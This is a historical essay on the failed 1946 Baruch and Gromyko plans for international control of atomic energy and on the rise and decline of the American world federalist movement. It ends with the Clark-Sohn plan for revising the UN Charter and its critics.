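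The scientists were unprepared, and secrecy made it hard for them to reply. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, so critics could not examine his reasoning. During the war, secrecy rules had also silenced Bush, Conant and Szilard, who expected the Soviet Union to succeed much sooner. Officials, including Truman, took Groves's estimate very seriously because he had access to more secrets than anyone who disagreed with him.

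The public did not know enough to judge what the United States would give up under a treaty to control atomic energy, or how soon its advantage would end. At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, a number that even many of its war planners did not know. In October 1947 about 60 percent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, although it had not yet made one.

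Despite the spy reports, the scientists won most of what they wanted in domestic law. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced an alternative to the May-Johnson bill, and the Federation campaigned for it. After the reports, Truman declined to insist on full civilian control, and senators added a committee that let the armed forces monitor atomic policy. But the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners.

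The same law made international cooperation harder. It imposed strict secrecy on a wide range of atomic information, and the most serious offences could carry the death penalty. It also barred exchanges of information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. These restrictions applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

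The McMahon Act was much easier to achieve than a treaty. The scientists had one bill to stop and another to support, both before Congress, whose members they could visit. They also knew more about the subject than nearly anyone who voted on it. International control required the consent of several governments, and American scientists could not lobby the most important of them, the Soviet government.

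### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier with many friends in Congress, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a messenger for somebody else's report and insisted on changing it. The scientists disliked the appointment but again had no effective response.

In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the proposed international authority and much of its control over dangerous plants. But he also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) describes this automatic punishment as going beyond the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Baruch also left more room for private mining companies than the report did.

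He was also firmer than the consultants about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and countries had agreed on punishments. Because one of the authority's early tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources near the beginning. The United States would keep its bombs until near the end and could withdraw before then with little loss.

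Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan five days later. Under his plan, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported, countries would sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six months. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information and another would advise on preventing harmful use. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

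| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | International authority owns or leases all useful deposits | Authority controls it, with more room for private mining | No international ownership |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Protection against violators | Early warning and a balance of plants among countries | Agreed punishments, with no veto | National criminal law and, as Gromyko later added, Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |
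| American bombs | Production ends at a stage to be negotiated | Production ends and bombs go once controls and punishments are in force | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the American monopoly continued. Gromyko's plan would have removed the American bombs before anybody had a reliable way to discover Soviet ones. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

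The argument over the veto probably mattered less than the time spent on it suggests. The only punishment likely to stop a great power was war, and the United States did not need the Security Council's permission to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that removing the veto would have had any strategic value. The proposal to remove it did give the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse the plan. American newspapers mostly praised Baruch's speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

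### Negotiating for an audience

Baruch told the commission that public opinion supported "a world movement toward security" and that people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He followed the polls closely, and in September 1946, during the negotiations, he worried about even the smallest changes in support for his proposals. His team decided that it could not accept Gromyko's plan but did not want to reject it openly so soon, so it leaked its decision to the press through anonymous sources.

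Such attention did not make him more willing to compromise. Some officials thought they could satisfy the public simply by negotiating, and could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Voters could see whether the government had made an offer, but they could not easily tell whether it had designed the offer to succeed. British voters had had the same difficulty with the sanctions on Italy. A more committed constituency might have demanded changes to Baruch's plan, but a public that followed the subject only occasionally was unlikely to.

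Public opinion had more effect when it ruled out an option. Zaidi and Dafoe report that officials never fully explored an "atomic league", an alternative to international control that emphasized preventive war, because the public disliked the idea of such a war. A 1948 government policy paper on atomic warfare did not say whether the United States would use the bomb first, partly to avoid upsetting the public.

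### The Soviet side

The UN commission claimed in its findings of December 1946 that only its proposed system would enjoy "the support of the peoples of all countries" (Wilson Center 1946). Nobody could find out whether this was true in the Soviet Union. The government and the Communist Party controlled the press, independent pollsters could not work there, and scientists could not form an organisation to lobby for a treaty. When the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about how Lavrentii Beria, the former secret police chief, was running the bomb project, he lost the directorship of his institute.

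In Putnam's terms, the domestic table in Moscow was Stalin and a few people around him. American campaigners had no way to widen the range of agreements these men would accept. In 1947 Szilard tried to reach them by publishing a "Letter to Stalin" in the *Bulletin*, which asked Stalin to speak directly to the American people. He did not deliver it separately to the Soviet government. The Justice Department considered prosecuting him under a law that forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments.

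Stalin paid attention to how his government looked abroad. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables he exchanged with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 28 October, Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". In November, after Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control, Stalin approved an addition calling for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

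This was a real change in the Soviet proposals, and foreign criticism probably helped cause it. But Stalin kept the veto and did not slow the crash bomb programme he had begun in August 1945. Gromyko recalled forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A recollection that late is weak evidence by itself, but Stalin's decision to start the programme before he had seen any American plan supports it.

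Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the negotiations failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The Americans never tested whether Stalin would have accepted better terms, since Baruch offered him a plan that he could be expected to refuse. Still, a larger American movement would have struggled to get a more generous plan past a Senate that was worried about spies, and Stalin would then have had to accept it. The scientists had little influence over the Senate after February 1946 and none over Stalin.

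Ten members of the commission voted for the plan on 31 December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto any action in the UN Security Council. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, though the debate continued. By 1948 the United States was itself proposing to suspend the commission's work, which the Soviet bloc opposed in the Security Council.

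### The scientists under suspicion

Many scientists had also given up by then. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had done more than anyone to design the international authority, asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the negotiations because he no longer trusted the Soviet government. Soviet conduct had done more to change his mind than pressure at home. Other scientists had reason to fear for their jobs. As early as 1946, rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge had weakened support for international control among the scientists.

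The campaign depended on public trust in scientists, which investigators could damage without proving anything. In March 1948 the House committee called Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Condon had written for *One World or None* and, like many scientists in the movement, had foreign contacts and progressive politics. The more openly scientists argued for cooperation with the Soviet Union, the more easily opponents could question their loyalty.

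Officials had never entirely respected the scientists' political judgement either. After a meeting in 1945, Truman described Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist". The diplomat George Kennan, who met members of the movement in 1946, reported that they were as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens". Kennan was right that they had underestimated how hard it would be to reach agreement with Stalin. But the scientists' estimates of how long the American monopoly would last had been much more accurate than Groves's. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb.

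## The world federalists and their critics, 1945 to 1958

Some campaigners for an international authority over uranium thought it would not be enough. World federalists wanted states to transfer limited powers, above all over war and arms, to a world federation that would make and enforce law. They expected governments to abandon any weaker arrangement as soon as a war began. Their largest American organisation gained almost 30,000 members in its first two years and lost about as many over the next seven.

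### Reves's case for a federation

The movement's most influential book, Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, came out in June 1945, two months before Hiroshima. Reves was a Hungarian-born publisher who had syndicated Winston Churchill's newspaper articles before the war. The Spectator's *The Scapegoat* (1947), a review of the British edition, notes that the book's immense success came only after the bomb fell. Albert Einstein called the book the answer to the political problem of the time.

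Reves, in *The Anatomy of Peace*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People judge world affairs from inside their own nation, much as astronomers before Copernicus judged the heavens from the earth. Each nation therefore sees its own army as a defence and its neighbour's as a threat.
2. Capitalism, socialism and religion have all failed to bring peace, because each of them gave way to the nation-state.
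3. Wars occur wherever groups with unlimited power over their own affairs come into contact. It makes no difference whether the groups are tribes, dynasties, cities or nations.
4. Such groups stop fighting one another when they hand that power to a larger unit above them, as feudal lords did to kings.
5. Treaties, leagues and collective security fail because they leave the power where it was. Peace needs law that applies to individuals, with courts and police to enforce it.
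6. Sovereignty belongs to the people, who already entrust some of it to towns and some to nations. They can entrust a further part to a world government without losing it.
7. Industry has made the world too interdependent to stay divided, so a single government will come either by agreement or by conquest.

The World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* treats the claims about when wars start and stop as the essence of federalist doctrine. These claims are also the easiest part of it to attack. Federalists liked to cite England and Scotland, which stopped fighting after they united. But the American states had lived under one federal government for 72 years when they began the bloodiest war in their history. Sovereignty alone also doesn't explain why wars start, since most sovereign neighbours are at peace most of the time. The Spectator's reviewer objected that only two sovereign states threatened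 the peace in 1947.

Reves had a better case against treaties. A court can have a person arrested, but the only way to compel a state is to threaten it with force. Baratta (2004), in *The Politics of World Federation*, traces this argument to Alexander Hamilton, who made it about the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that loosely joined the American states before 1787. Under the Articles, Congress could make demands on the states but had no authority over their citizens. Bernard Baruch's "sure punishment" for countries that broke the rules on atomic energy had the same defect.

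Socialists rejected Reves's account of what states fight about. Draper (1949), in *World Government*, agreed that peace required a world government, but thought that governments fought over markets, colonies and investments, and would not give up the means of winning them just because they were warned that war was dangerous. The philosopher Susanne Langer's position in *World Law and World Reform* was compatible with both views. She argued that business had become worldwide but no court could settle the resulting disputes, so governments backed their citizens' claims with threats, and each threat endangered many other countries.

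If Reves was right, there was little point in half-measures. Federalists quoted David Lloyd George, the former British prime minister, on the danger of leaping a chasm in two jumps. This belief made it hard for them to decide what to think of the United Nations. The essayist E. B. White, a federalist, ridiculed it as a group of sovereign nations sworn to prevent each other from committing aggression. Most federalist organisations supported the UN anyway, because it was the only world organisation.

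### Security alone, or justice as well

Federalists agreed that a world government should control armies but disagreed about what else it should do. Those who would give it only the powers needed to prevent war became known as minimalists. Their leading thinker was Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer who had advised the US government in both world wars. Clark thought national governments would hand over very little power at first, and that members could amend the constitution later if the federation proved trustworthy.

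The opposing group, the maximalists, gathered at the University of Chicago. Its chancellor, Robert Hutchins, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a professor of literature, led a Committee to Frame a World Constitution, which met for more than two years and published a draft in March 1948. The preamble made justice a condition of peace, so the draft gave the world government power to levy taxes, issue money, regulate trade and migration, plan economic development, and supervise changes to borders. Voters in nine regions would choose electors, who would together elect an assembly of 99 people, so that each member represented the whole world.

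Borgese argued that a government with powers over security alone would be a world police state. It would protect the existing distribution of land and wealth, including the colonial empires, against anyone who tried to change it by force, and would offer no other way to change it. A campaign that hoped for support in India or Africa needed an answer to this objection. But each power on the committee's list gave somebody in the rich countries a reason to object. It is hard to imagine two thirds of the United States Senate in 1948 giving a world assembly a say over immigration. *World Government*, a 1948 article in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, warned that the Chicago plan would create a government with effectively complete power, and recommended that readers distinguish it from a limited federation.

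Even a limited federation would have required major concessions from the Soviet Union. Draper listed the ones that federalist pamphlets implied. Stalin would have to give up control of his armed forces, admit foreign inspectors, and let foreign police arrest Soviet citizens. Draper thought no totalitarian government could survive these concessions, so none would agree to them.

Clarence Streit, an American journalist, avoided the problem by leaving out the Soviet Union. In *Union Now* (1939) he proposed a federation of democracies around the North Atlantic, which other countries could join as they became democratic. Supporters of a universal federation replied that this would only be a tighter alliance on one side of the next war. *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* (1955) finds that people who wanted to include every country nearly always wanted the federation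 to have limited powers, while those who would start with fewer countries tended to want broader ones. This makes sense, because countries with little in common can agree to share only a few powers.

### Chapters, students and state legislatures

In February 1947 several rival federalist groups met at Asheville, North Carolina. According to Mountain Xpress, about 1,000 people came through a near blizzard to the opening session, where the poet Carl Sandburg spoke. Americans United for World Government, World Federalists, Student Federalists, and two smaller groups from Massachusetts and Georgia merged to form United World Federalists. The minimalists won the argument over the programme, and the new organisation's subtitle committed it to "limited powers adequate to prevent war". Cord Meyer, a 26-year-old former Marine who had lost an eye on Guam, became president.

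In *The United World Federalists*, Yoder quotes the founders' aim of creating "an irresistible political force" to push elected representatives towards federation, and describes how the organisation pursued it. Members paid three dollars a year and belonged to local chapters. Draper noted that the chapters followed congressional districts, or state assembly districts in New York City, so that each had a particular politician to lobby. The League to Enforce Peace had held its large meetings by region, and a congressman can ignore a regional resolution more easily than a delegation of his own voters.

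The groups that merged had about 18,000 members. By 1949 the merged organisation had 720 chapters and between 45,000 and 50,000 members, depending on the source. Harris Wofford, later a United States senator, had founded Student Federalists in 1942, and over the next several years it formed 367 chapters in high schools and colleges.

United World Federalists' 720 chapters and 45,000 members were respectable numbers for a new organisation, but the chapters averaged about 60 people each. The organisation had enrolled about one American in 3,000, whereas the League of Nations Union had enrolled roughly one Briton in 110 at its height. Dues could bring in at most about $135,000 a year, so the $550,000 expansion programme that Meyer announced in November 1948 must have depended largely on donors. The only very large gift to the wider movement, $1 million from the heiress Anita McCormick Blaine,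 went to a separate foundation.

State legislatures gave the federalists their easiest victories. Robert Lee Humber, a lawyer from North Carolina, travelled to state capitals asking for resolutions in favour of world federation. He had persuaded 16 legislatures by 1948, and Wofford and Daley report that more than half of all state legislatures passed some such resolution between 1941 and 1951. State legislatures do not ratify treaties, so their members could support a resolution without making a binding decision. This made it easy for Humber, working mostly alone, to win their votes, but it also meant that others could easily reverse them later.

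### What the polls and referendums measured

According to Yoder, Gallup found in 1946 that 52 percent of Americans wanted their country to take part in abolishing national armed forces and having an international police force keep the peace, while 24 percent opposed this and 22 percent were undecided. In 1948 Meyer told the *New York Times* that a Roper poll showed 63 percent support for the United States taking the first step towards turning the United Nations into a federation. This is Meyer's description of the question, and he had an interest in making it sound like his own programme.

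The Gallup result is surprising because, in a May 1946 poll, 61 percent of Americans wanted to keep making atomic bombs. Even if the two samples differed somewhat, more than a tenth of the public apparently wanted both to keep making bombs and to abolish the armed forces that would drop them. They may have wanted bombs only until the police force existed. They may also have said yes to a pleasant idea that nobody expected to happen soon. Gallup did not tell respondents who would command the police force, how many votes the Soviet Union would have, or what would happen if another country cheated.

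The referendums had a similar weakness. In November 1948 Connecticut voters approved the federalist position by 130,548 to 11,467, a larger margin than in an earlier Massachusetts vote. But about 880,000 people in the state voted for president that day, so roughly five in six voters either were not asked the question or left it blank.

Candidates for Congress were just as supportive. Of 65 who answered a questionnaire in 1946, 53 approved of making the United Nations a federation that could pass laws by majority vote, and only seven disapproved. Many hundreds of candidates ran that year, though, and those with no interest in the subject had no reason to reply. None of these figures measures how much people cared about the issue. Henry Wallace, the one presidential candidate whom Baratta counts as a world federalist, won 2.4 percent of the vote in 1948. But he also ran on many other issues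 and had Communist support, which drove away people who might have liked his views on federation.

### Resolution 64

The federalists' greatest success in Washington was House Concurrent Resolution 64, introduced in June 1949. It declared that American foreign policy should aim to strengthen the United Nations and turn it into "a world federation" that any country could join. The federation would make and enforce world law, but with only the powers it needed to keep the peace. Baratta and Pointer (2019) count 111 sponsors in the House, about a quarter of its members, while Wofford and Daley count 91. A companion resolution had 21 sponsors in the Senate. John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford both signed, and Richard Nixon supported a similar measure.

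That month 8,000 people attended a rally for the resolution at Madison Square Garden in New York, where Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas was the main speaker. Committees of both chambers held hearings, but neither chamber passed the resolution.

The sponsors risked less than the list of names suggests. A concurrent resolution has no legal force, and this one stated a long-term objective without a date. A year earlier the federalists had supported a more demanding resolution, which asked the president to call a conference to revise the United Nations Charter. Senator Tom Connally's resolution of 1943 had also won wide agreement by being vague, but the government then produced a treaty and campaigned for it. No administration was preparing a treaty for world federation that the 1949 endorsement could have helped to pass.

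### Decline after 1950

The federalists' opponents organised before the Korean War began in June 1950. That February, witnesses from the Veterans of Foreign Wars and several patriotic societies, including the Dames of the Loyal Legion and the Society of the War of 1812, called United World Federalists subversive at the Senate hearings. The same year Joseph Kamp, a nationalist pamphleteer, published *We Must Abolish These United States*, which claimed to reveal the federalists' real purpose and listed the members of Congress who had supported them.

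State legislatures then began to withdraw their resolutions. Virginia's senate explained that world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty", though this was already true when legislatures passed the resolutions. In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a ban on money for any organisation that directly or indirectly promoted world government or world citizenship. The ban mainly targeted UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture.

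According to *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy*, the Korean War seemed at first to support the federalists, who had been predicting that the world would "federate or disintegrate". The Security Council could authorise the defence of South Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, which also supported the federalists' complaints about the veto. But American soldiers were soon fighting Chinese soldiers, and a federation that included the communist countries became very hard to recommend. Uhl (1953), in *The Assault on the UN*, describes how disappointment with the war strengthened people who had never liked the United Nations. In March 1953, a former commander of the American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, said that the United States should leave the UN.

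United World Federalists had about 47,000 members in 1949, 40,000 in 1951 and 17,000 in 1956. Its annual income fell from over $180,000 to about $65,000. Its leaders spent much of this period defending their loyalty. When an American Legion official in Hagerstown, Maryland, challenged the organisation's president, the editor Norman Cousins, he replied that his real flag was the American one. He said he had once addressed a communist-front meeting at the State Department's request and had needed a police escort to get out. Alan Cranston, his predecessor, stressed that communists could not join. By then Cord Meyer had left to join the Central Intelligence Agency.

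The federalists also divided over what to do if the Soviet Union refused to join. In 1947 their first assembly rejected anyone who would exclude it or welcome its refusal. Two years later Draper reported that they would accept a federation of the willing countries if Stalin said no, although they had explained very well why it would not bring peace. In 1951 the assembly endorsed such a partial federation. The student members broke away that year, chiefly in a dispute about money.

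Yoder blames the leaders, who he thinks never quite believed their own case and destroyed the organisation's purpose by presenting it as a patriotic aid to containing communism. The change of message is well documented, but it does not explain the decline. The Chicago group never softened its proposals, but its magazine, *Common Cause*, still closed in 1951. In Britain, which had no anti-communist campaign on the American scale, the MP Henry Usborne had been organising unofficial elections to a world constitutional convention. When the convention met in Geneva in December 1950, hardly any of the people who came had been elected.

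The failures outside the United States suggest that the Cold War was the main cause. The universal federation that most federalists wanted needed Soviet agreement, and by 1949 Moscow radio was calling Meyer "the fig leaf of American imperialism". People could still believe in such a federation after that, but they had less reason to give their free time to it.

There is also good evidence that the attacks on loyalty did damage of their own, particularly among officials. Legislatures reversed earlier votes under pressure from the groups making the accusations. The effect on ordinary members is harder to prove, because people who stop paying dues seldom say why. A California teacher won more than $50,000 in damages in 1953 after a broadcaster called her a communist because she belonged to United World Federalists. Many members probably did not want to risk a similar accusation, since they could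 not be sure of winning in court. The internal quarrels look more like a result of the decline than a cause, since the worst of them came after the war had begun.

Uhl reports that polls in 1953 still showed overwhelming belief in the United Nations, so the public had not turned against international organisation in general. But opponents of a stronger UN had organised, including the American Legion with its roughly three million members, while supporters were leaving the federalist movement. The federalists had never brought their own proposal to a vote. In February 1954 the Senate voted 60 to 31 for a constitutional amendment to limit the domestic effect of treaties and other international agreements, one vote short of the two thirds it needed. The amendment was a version of a proposal by Senator John Bricker.

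### Does community have to come first?

Some critics thought the federalists would have failed even without the Cold War, because they were doing things in the wrong order. The best known was Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian and political writer. Niebuhr (1942) had already divided thinkers about the post-war world into idealists, who wanted a single global government, and realists, who doubted that one was possible. Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, quotes a 1946 article in which Niebuhr wrote that every human community had "a long history of organic cohesion" before it began to change itself deliberately.

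Niebuhr gave the full argument in "The Illusion of World Government", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1949. He argued that people do not create governments simply by deciding to have them, although a tyrant can impose one, and that a government has only a limited ability to unite a community that is not already united. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers because most people obey without being forced. If half the population regards the law as the other half's weapon, sending more police means civil war.

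He then looked for forces that might already be uniting the world. Trade connected countries, but it also produced resentment of the richest one. People everywhere feared atomic war, but he thought they feared particular enemies more. Some moral feeling was shared, but it was too weak to make Americans and Russians trust a common parliament. He concluded that the world had some of the materials for a community but far from enough for a government, and that diplomats should keep the United Nations going as a place where the two sides could meet.

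Some church leaders wanted to pursue world government and a world community with common moral principles together. Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community* (1946) described them as twin long-term objectives. *Problem of World Government*, a law journal comment from the same period, criticized the movement's logicians for trying to replace experience with logic.

World federalists answered their critics by citing the American founding. In 1787 the 13 states had separate currencies and trade barriers, and many of their citizens thought of themselves as Virginians or New Yorkers first. The delegates at Philadelphia wrote a constitution anyway, and national feeling grew under the government it created. The founders had not waited for a consensus. Ratification was close in several states, including New York, which approved by 30 votes to 27, and Virginia, by 89 to 79.

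Cranston questioned the premise as well. In 1950 he said that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully, and that like-minded people would hardly need a government. Chester Bowles, another leading federalist, said a world government's purpose was to keep Russia and America apart. Langer added that political institutions carry moral feeling, so sharing courts and laws may help people learn to think of strangers as fellow citizens.

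The American founding supports the federalists' case less strongly than they believed. Most of the free population shared a language and a legal tradition, and the states had just fought a war together under a common congress. Niebuhr pointed out that the phrase "a more perfect Union" in the Constitution's preamble implies that a union already existed. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. credited American unity less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. Draper went further and argued that rival powers with vital interests at stake had only ever united through conquest.

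But the close votes count against a strict version of Niebuhr's view. If a government needed a fully formed community first, the United States could not have started when it did. The Constitution built on existing ties and then strengthened them. The practical question is how much community must exist beforehand, and neither side in the 1940s could give a more precise answer than "a lot" or "a little".

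### Mitrany and institutions without a movement

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, thought people could avoid the question. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he argued that international bodies should grow task by task, and that people would become loyal to them because they were useful. This approach became known as functionalism.

Governments would begin with a need they could not meet alone, such as regulating air routes, managing a river or controlling a disease. They would create an agency for that task, include the countries it concerned, and give it only the authority the work required. People who depended on the agency would have an interest in keeping it. As such agencies multiplied, they would need to coordinate with one another, and governments would find that they had handed much of their business to shared agencies. Mitrany admired the Tennessee Valley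 Authority, which managed a river system across seven American states without any change to their borders or constitutions.

Mitrany's method doesn't need mass support at the start. Officials and engineers can found a postal union with little public interest, and some of its users become supporters later. Federalists needed public support first. He also thought that arguing openly about sovereignty encouraged people to defend it.

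Mitrany's argument is weak where it moves from rivers and letters to weapons. Countries had cooperated over the post since 1874 and still fought two world wars. Governments can accept every useful agency and keep their armies, and they are unlikely to treat a task as technical if it affects their security. Like Mitrany's agencies, the international uranium authority that Lilienthal's board had proposed had one task and the powers to match it, but Stalin did not see it as a technical service.

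### How earlier communities had formed

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues published *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, a study of how groups of people had stopped expecting war with one another. They called such a group a security community, and distinguished between amalgamated ones, which share a government, and pluralistic ones, whose members remain independent states.

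They examined about ten historical cases from Europe and North America, including some that had failed. The cases included the formation of the United States and its breakdown in 1861, the unions of England with Wales and Scotland, the unification of Germany, Italy and Switzerland, the Habsburg Empire, and the unions that Ireland and Norway eventually left. For each, they asked which conditions were present when the community held together and which were missing when it did not.

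The results counted against Reves's argument. Pluralistic security communities were easier to establish and maintain than amalgamated ones. War between Norway and Sweden became less likely after they dissolved their union in 1905. The United States and Canada had stopped preparing to fight each other even though they did not share a government. Peace between states therefore did not require a common government with a monopoly of force, and such a government could give its members something new to fight over if they were not ready for it.

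The study supported Niebuhr more than it supported the federalists. Deutsch's team found nine conditions that seemed essential to a lasting amalgamated community, including compatible values, expectations of economic gain, much travel and communication between the populations, and governments able to respond to one another's needs. The United States and the Soviet Union met very few of them in 1957. But Niebuhr had put great weight on a common enemy, and the team concluded that a foreign military threat was helpful at most. Communities had also acquired the conditions gradually and in different orders, which suggests that people can work on institutions and ties at the same time.

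These findings come from a small number of cases in one part of the world, and they depend on judgements about matters such as whether values were "compatible" in 1707. They also offer little reassurance about two hostile powers with nuclear weapons, because a pluralistic community requires governments that can predict each other's behaviour and respond to it peacefully, and such a community may take generations to develop.

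### Organised interests in Europe

A more recent test was the European Coal and Steel Community, a joint body that began overseeing the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in 1952. Its High Authority could tax firms, fine them and issue decisions that bound them directly. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas studied how political parties, trade unions and business associations in the six countries had reacted to the Community.

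Haas found that the Community had needed support from enough organised groups that expected to gain something, rather than from a majority of convinced Europeans. He did not think it necessary to survey the general public. The groups' reasons could conflict. Some businesses wanted larger markets, and some unions wanted help for workers who lost their jobs. Some French politicians wanted a say over German steel, while some German politicians wanted to be treated as equals.

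Support also grew after the Community was set up. The German Social Democrats voted against it in 1952 but favoured further integration by the middle of the decade. French steelmakers had fought the plan, but they learned to lobby the High Authority. Groups that wanted something from the High Authority had to organise across borders, and those that found its powers too narrow asked for wider ones. Haas called the spread of integration from one field to another "spillover". In 1957 the six governments signed treaties for a general common market and a joint atomic energy agency.

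This is much better evidence for Mitrany's mechanism than the Universal Postal Union, though Haas, unlike Mitrany, did not think technical work could stay out of politics. He argued that the institution advanced because interest groups and parties fought over it. These groups were a real constituency because politicians needed their votes, money or cooperation. Most of them had never wanted a European federation for its own sake.

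The method worked less well for armies. In 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have merged much of their armed forces under common institutions. Four countries ratified it, but in August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected it on a procedural vote, 319 to 264, with Gaullists and Communists united against it. Many groups had found something to bargain for in coal and steel, but for a joint army the French mostly had to accept German soldiers and give up control of part of their own forces.

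The six countries were also neighbouring democracies with similar economies, and the United States was encouraging them to unite. A world body would have to include countries whose governments allowed no independent unions or business associations that could lobby it. Even in the United States, federalists could call on few organised interests, since nobody depended on world law for their income. In the year Haas's book appeared, Grenville Clark and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn published a detailed plan for revising the United Nations Charter. Many of the remaining federalists turned from recruiting members to teaching people what such a plan would contain.

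## World law as a design and a school subject, 1958 to 1967

The federalists who remained in the late 1950s had reasons to try teaching instead of recruiting. Their largest organisation had lost well over half its members, and state legislatures had withdrawn their endorsements of world federation about as easily as they had given them. Polls had not shown how many Americans would still want an international police force once they knew who would command it. Teaching was also safer than campaigning while opponents were calling federalists subversive, and it was easier to fund because gifts to an educational charity were tax-deductible and gifts to a lobby were not.

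According to *The Politics of World Federation*, Grenville Clark and the organisers of United World Federalists believed that world federation had to become a matter of domestic politics. But Clark, a lawyer, liked to begin with a draft. In 1940 he and a group of friends had written the bill that became America's first peacetime conscription law, before President Roosevelt was ready to propose one. In the 1950s he worked on a much larger piece of legislation with Louis Sohn, a Polish-born professor at Harvard Law School.

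### The United Nations Charter, rewritten

Clark and Sohn published *World Peace Through World Law* in 1958 and revised it in 1960 and 1966. The book rewrites the United Nations Charter article by article and adds annexes on matters such as inspection and finance. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta calls the design minimalist, although members could amend its constitution more easily than the existing Charter. Every country would belong to the revised United Nations, and none could leave.

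The General Assembly would become a legislature with primary responsibility for peace. Each country would have between one and 30 representatives, depending on its population, and the four largest (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) would have 30 each. National legislatures would choose the representatives at first, and voters would elect them later. Representatives would vote as individuals instead of following their governments' instructions. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council and carry out the Assembly's laws. The four largest countries would always have seats on it, but no member would have a veto.

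Disarmament would take ten years, after two preparatory years in which countries would declare their weapons and stop adding to them. Each country would then give up a tenth of its original forces and arms every year. A country that began with 1,000 tanks would have 900 after the first year, 500 after the fifth and none after the tenth. From then on it could keep only lightly armed police. A United Nations inspection service would check each step, and one country's failure to complete a step could delay the next for everybody. This was fairer than Bernard Baruch's plan of 1946, under which the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until near the end.

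Cheating becomes more dangerous as disarmament proceeds, even if countries disarm in equal steps. Twenty hidden atomic bombs would make little difference in the first year, when the great powers still had thousands, but in the tenth year they might give their owner control of a disarmed world. Clark and Sohn's answer was a Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 full-time volunteers, plus a reserve. It would be the only military force the plan allowed. If a country threatened others with hidden nuclear weapons, the Assembly could let the Peace Force use nuclear weapons held by a United Nations nuclear authority.

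The recruitment rules offered some protection to people who feared a world police state. No country could supply more than 3 percent of the Peace Force, so even at full strength the force would have at most 18,000 Americans and 18,000 Russians. A five-person military committee, with no members from the largest countries, would direct it under the Executive Council.

Countries that could no longer go to war would need another way to settle disputes. Legal disputes would go to the International Court of Justice. The plan added two bodies for political disputes: a World Conciliation Board of five mediators and a World Equity Tribunal of 15 people, whom the Assembly would elect for life. The tribunal could recommend a settlement even where existing law did not resolve the dispute, and the settlement would bind the parties if four fifths of the Assembly approved it. New world courts would try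 individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the disarmament laws. This met Alexander Hamilton's objection to coercing whole states.

The organisation could spend up to 2 percent of the world's annual output. National governments would collect the money, and each country's share would depend on its income. In an illustrative budget for 1980, the United States would have paid about 34 percent of the total. Some of the revenue would go to a development authority for poorer countries. The authority and the Equity Tribunal partly met the Chicago federalists' demand for justice as well as security.

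### Iceland and the United States

In 1958 the United States had about 175 million people and Iceland had about 170,000. Each had one vote in the General Assembly, so Iceland and one other small country could outvote the United States. If votes had been proportional to population, the United States would have had about 1,000 times as many as Iceland. Clark and Sohn's new voting system would have given the United States 30 votes and Iceland one, so 31 of the smallest countries would have had to combine to outvote the United States.

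The limit of 30 favoured the less populous of the large countries. China had about 650 million people, so each of its representatives would have stood for nearly 22 million, compared with fewer than 6 million for each American representative.

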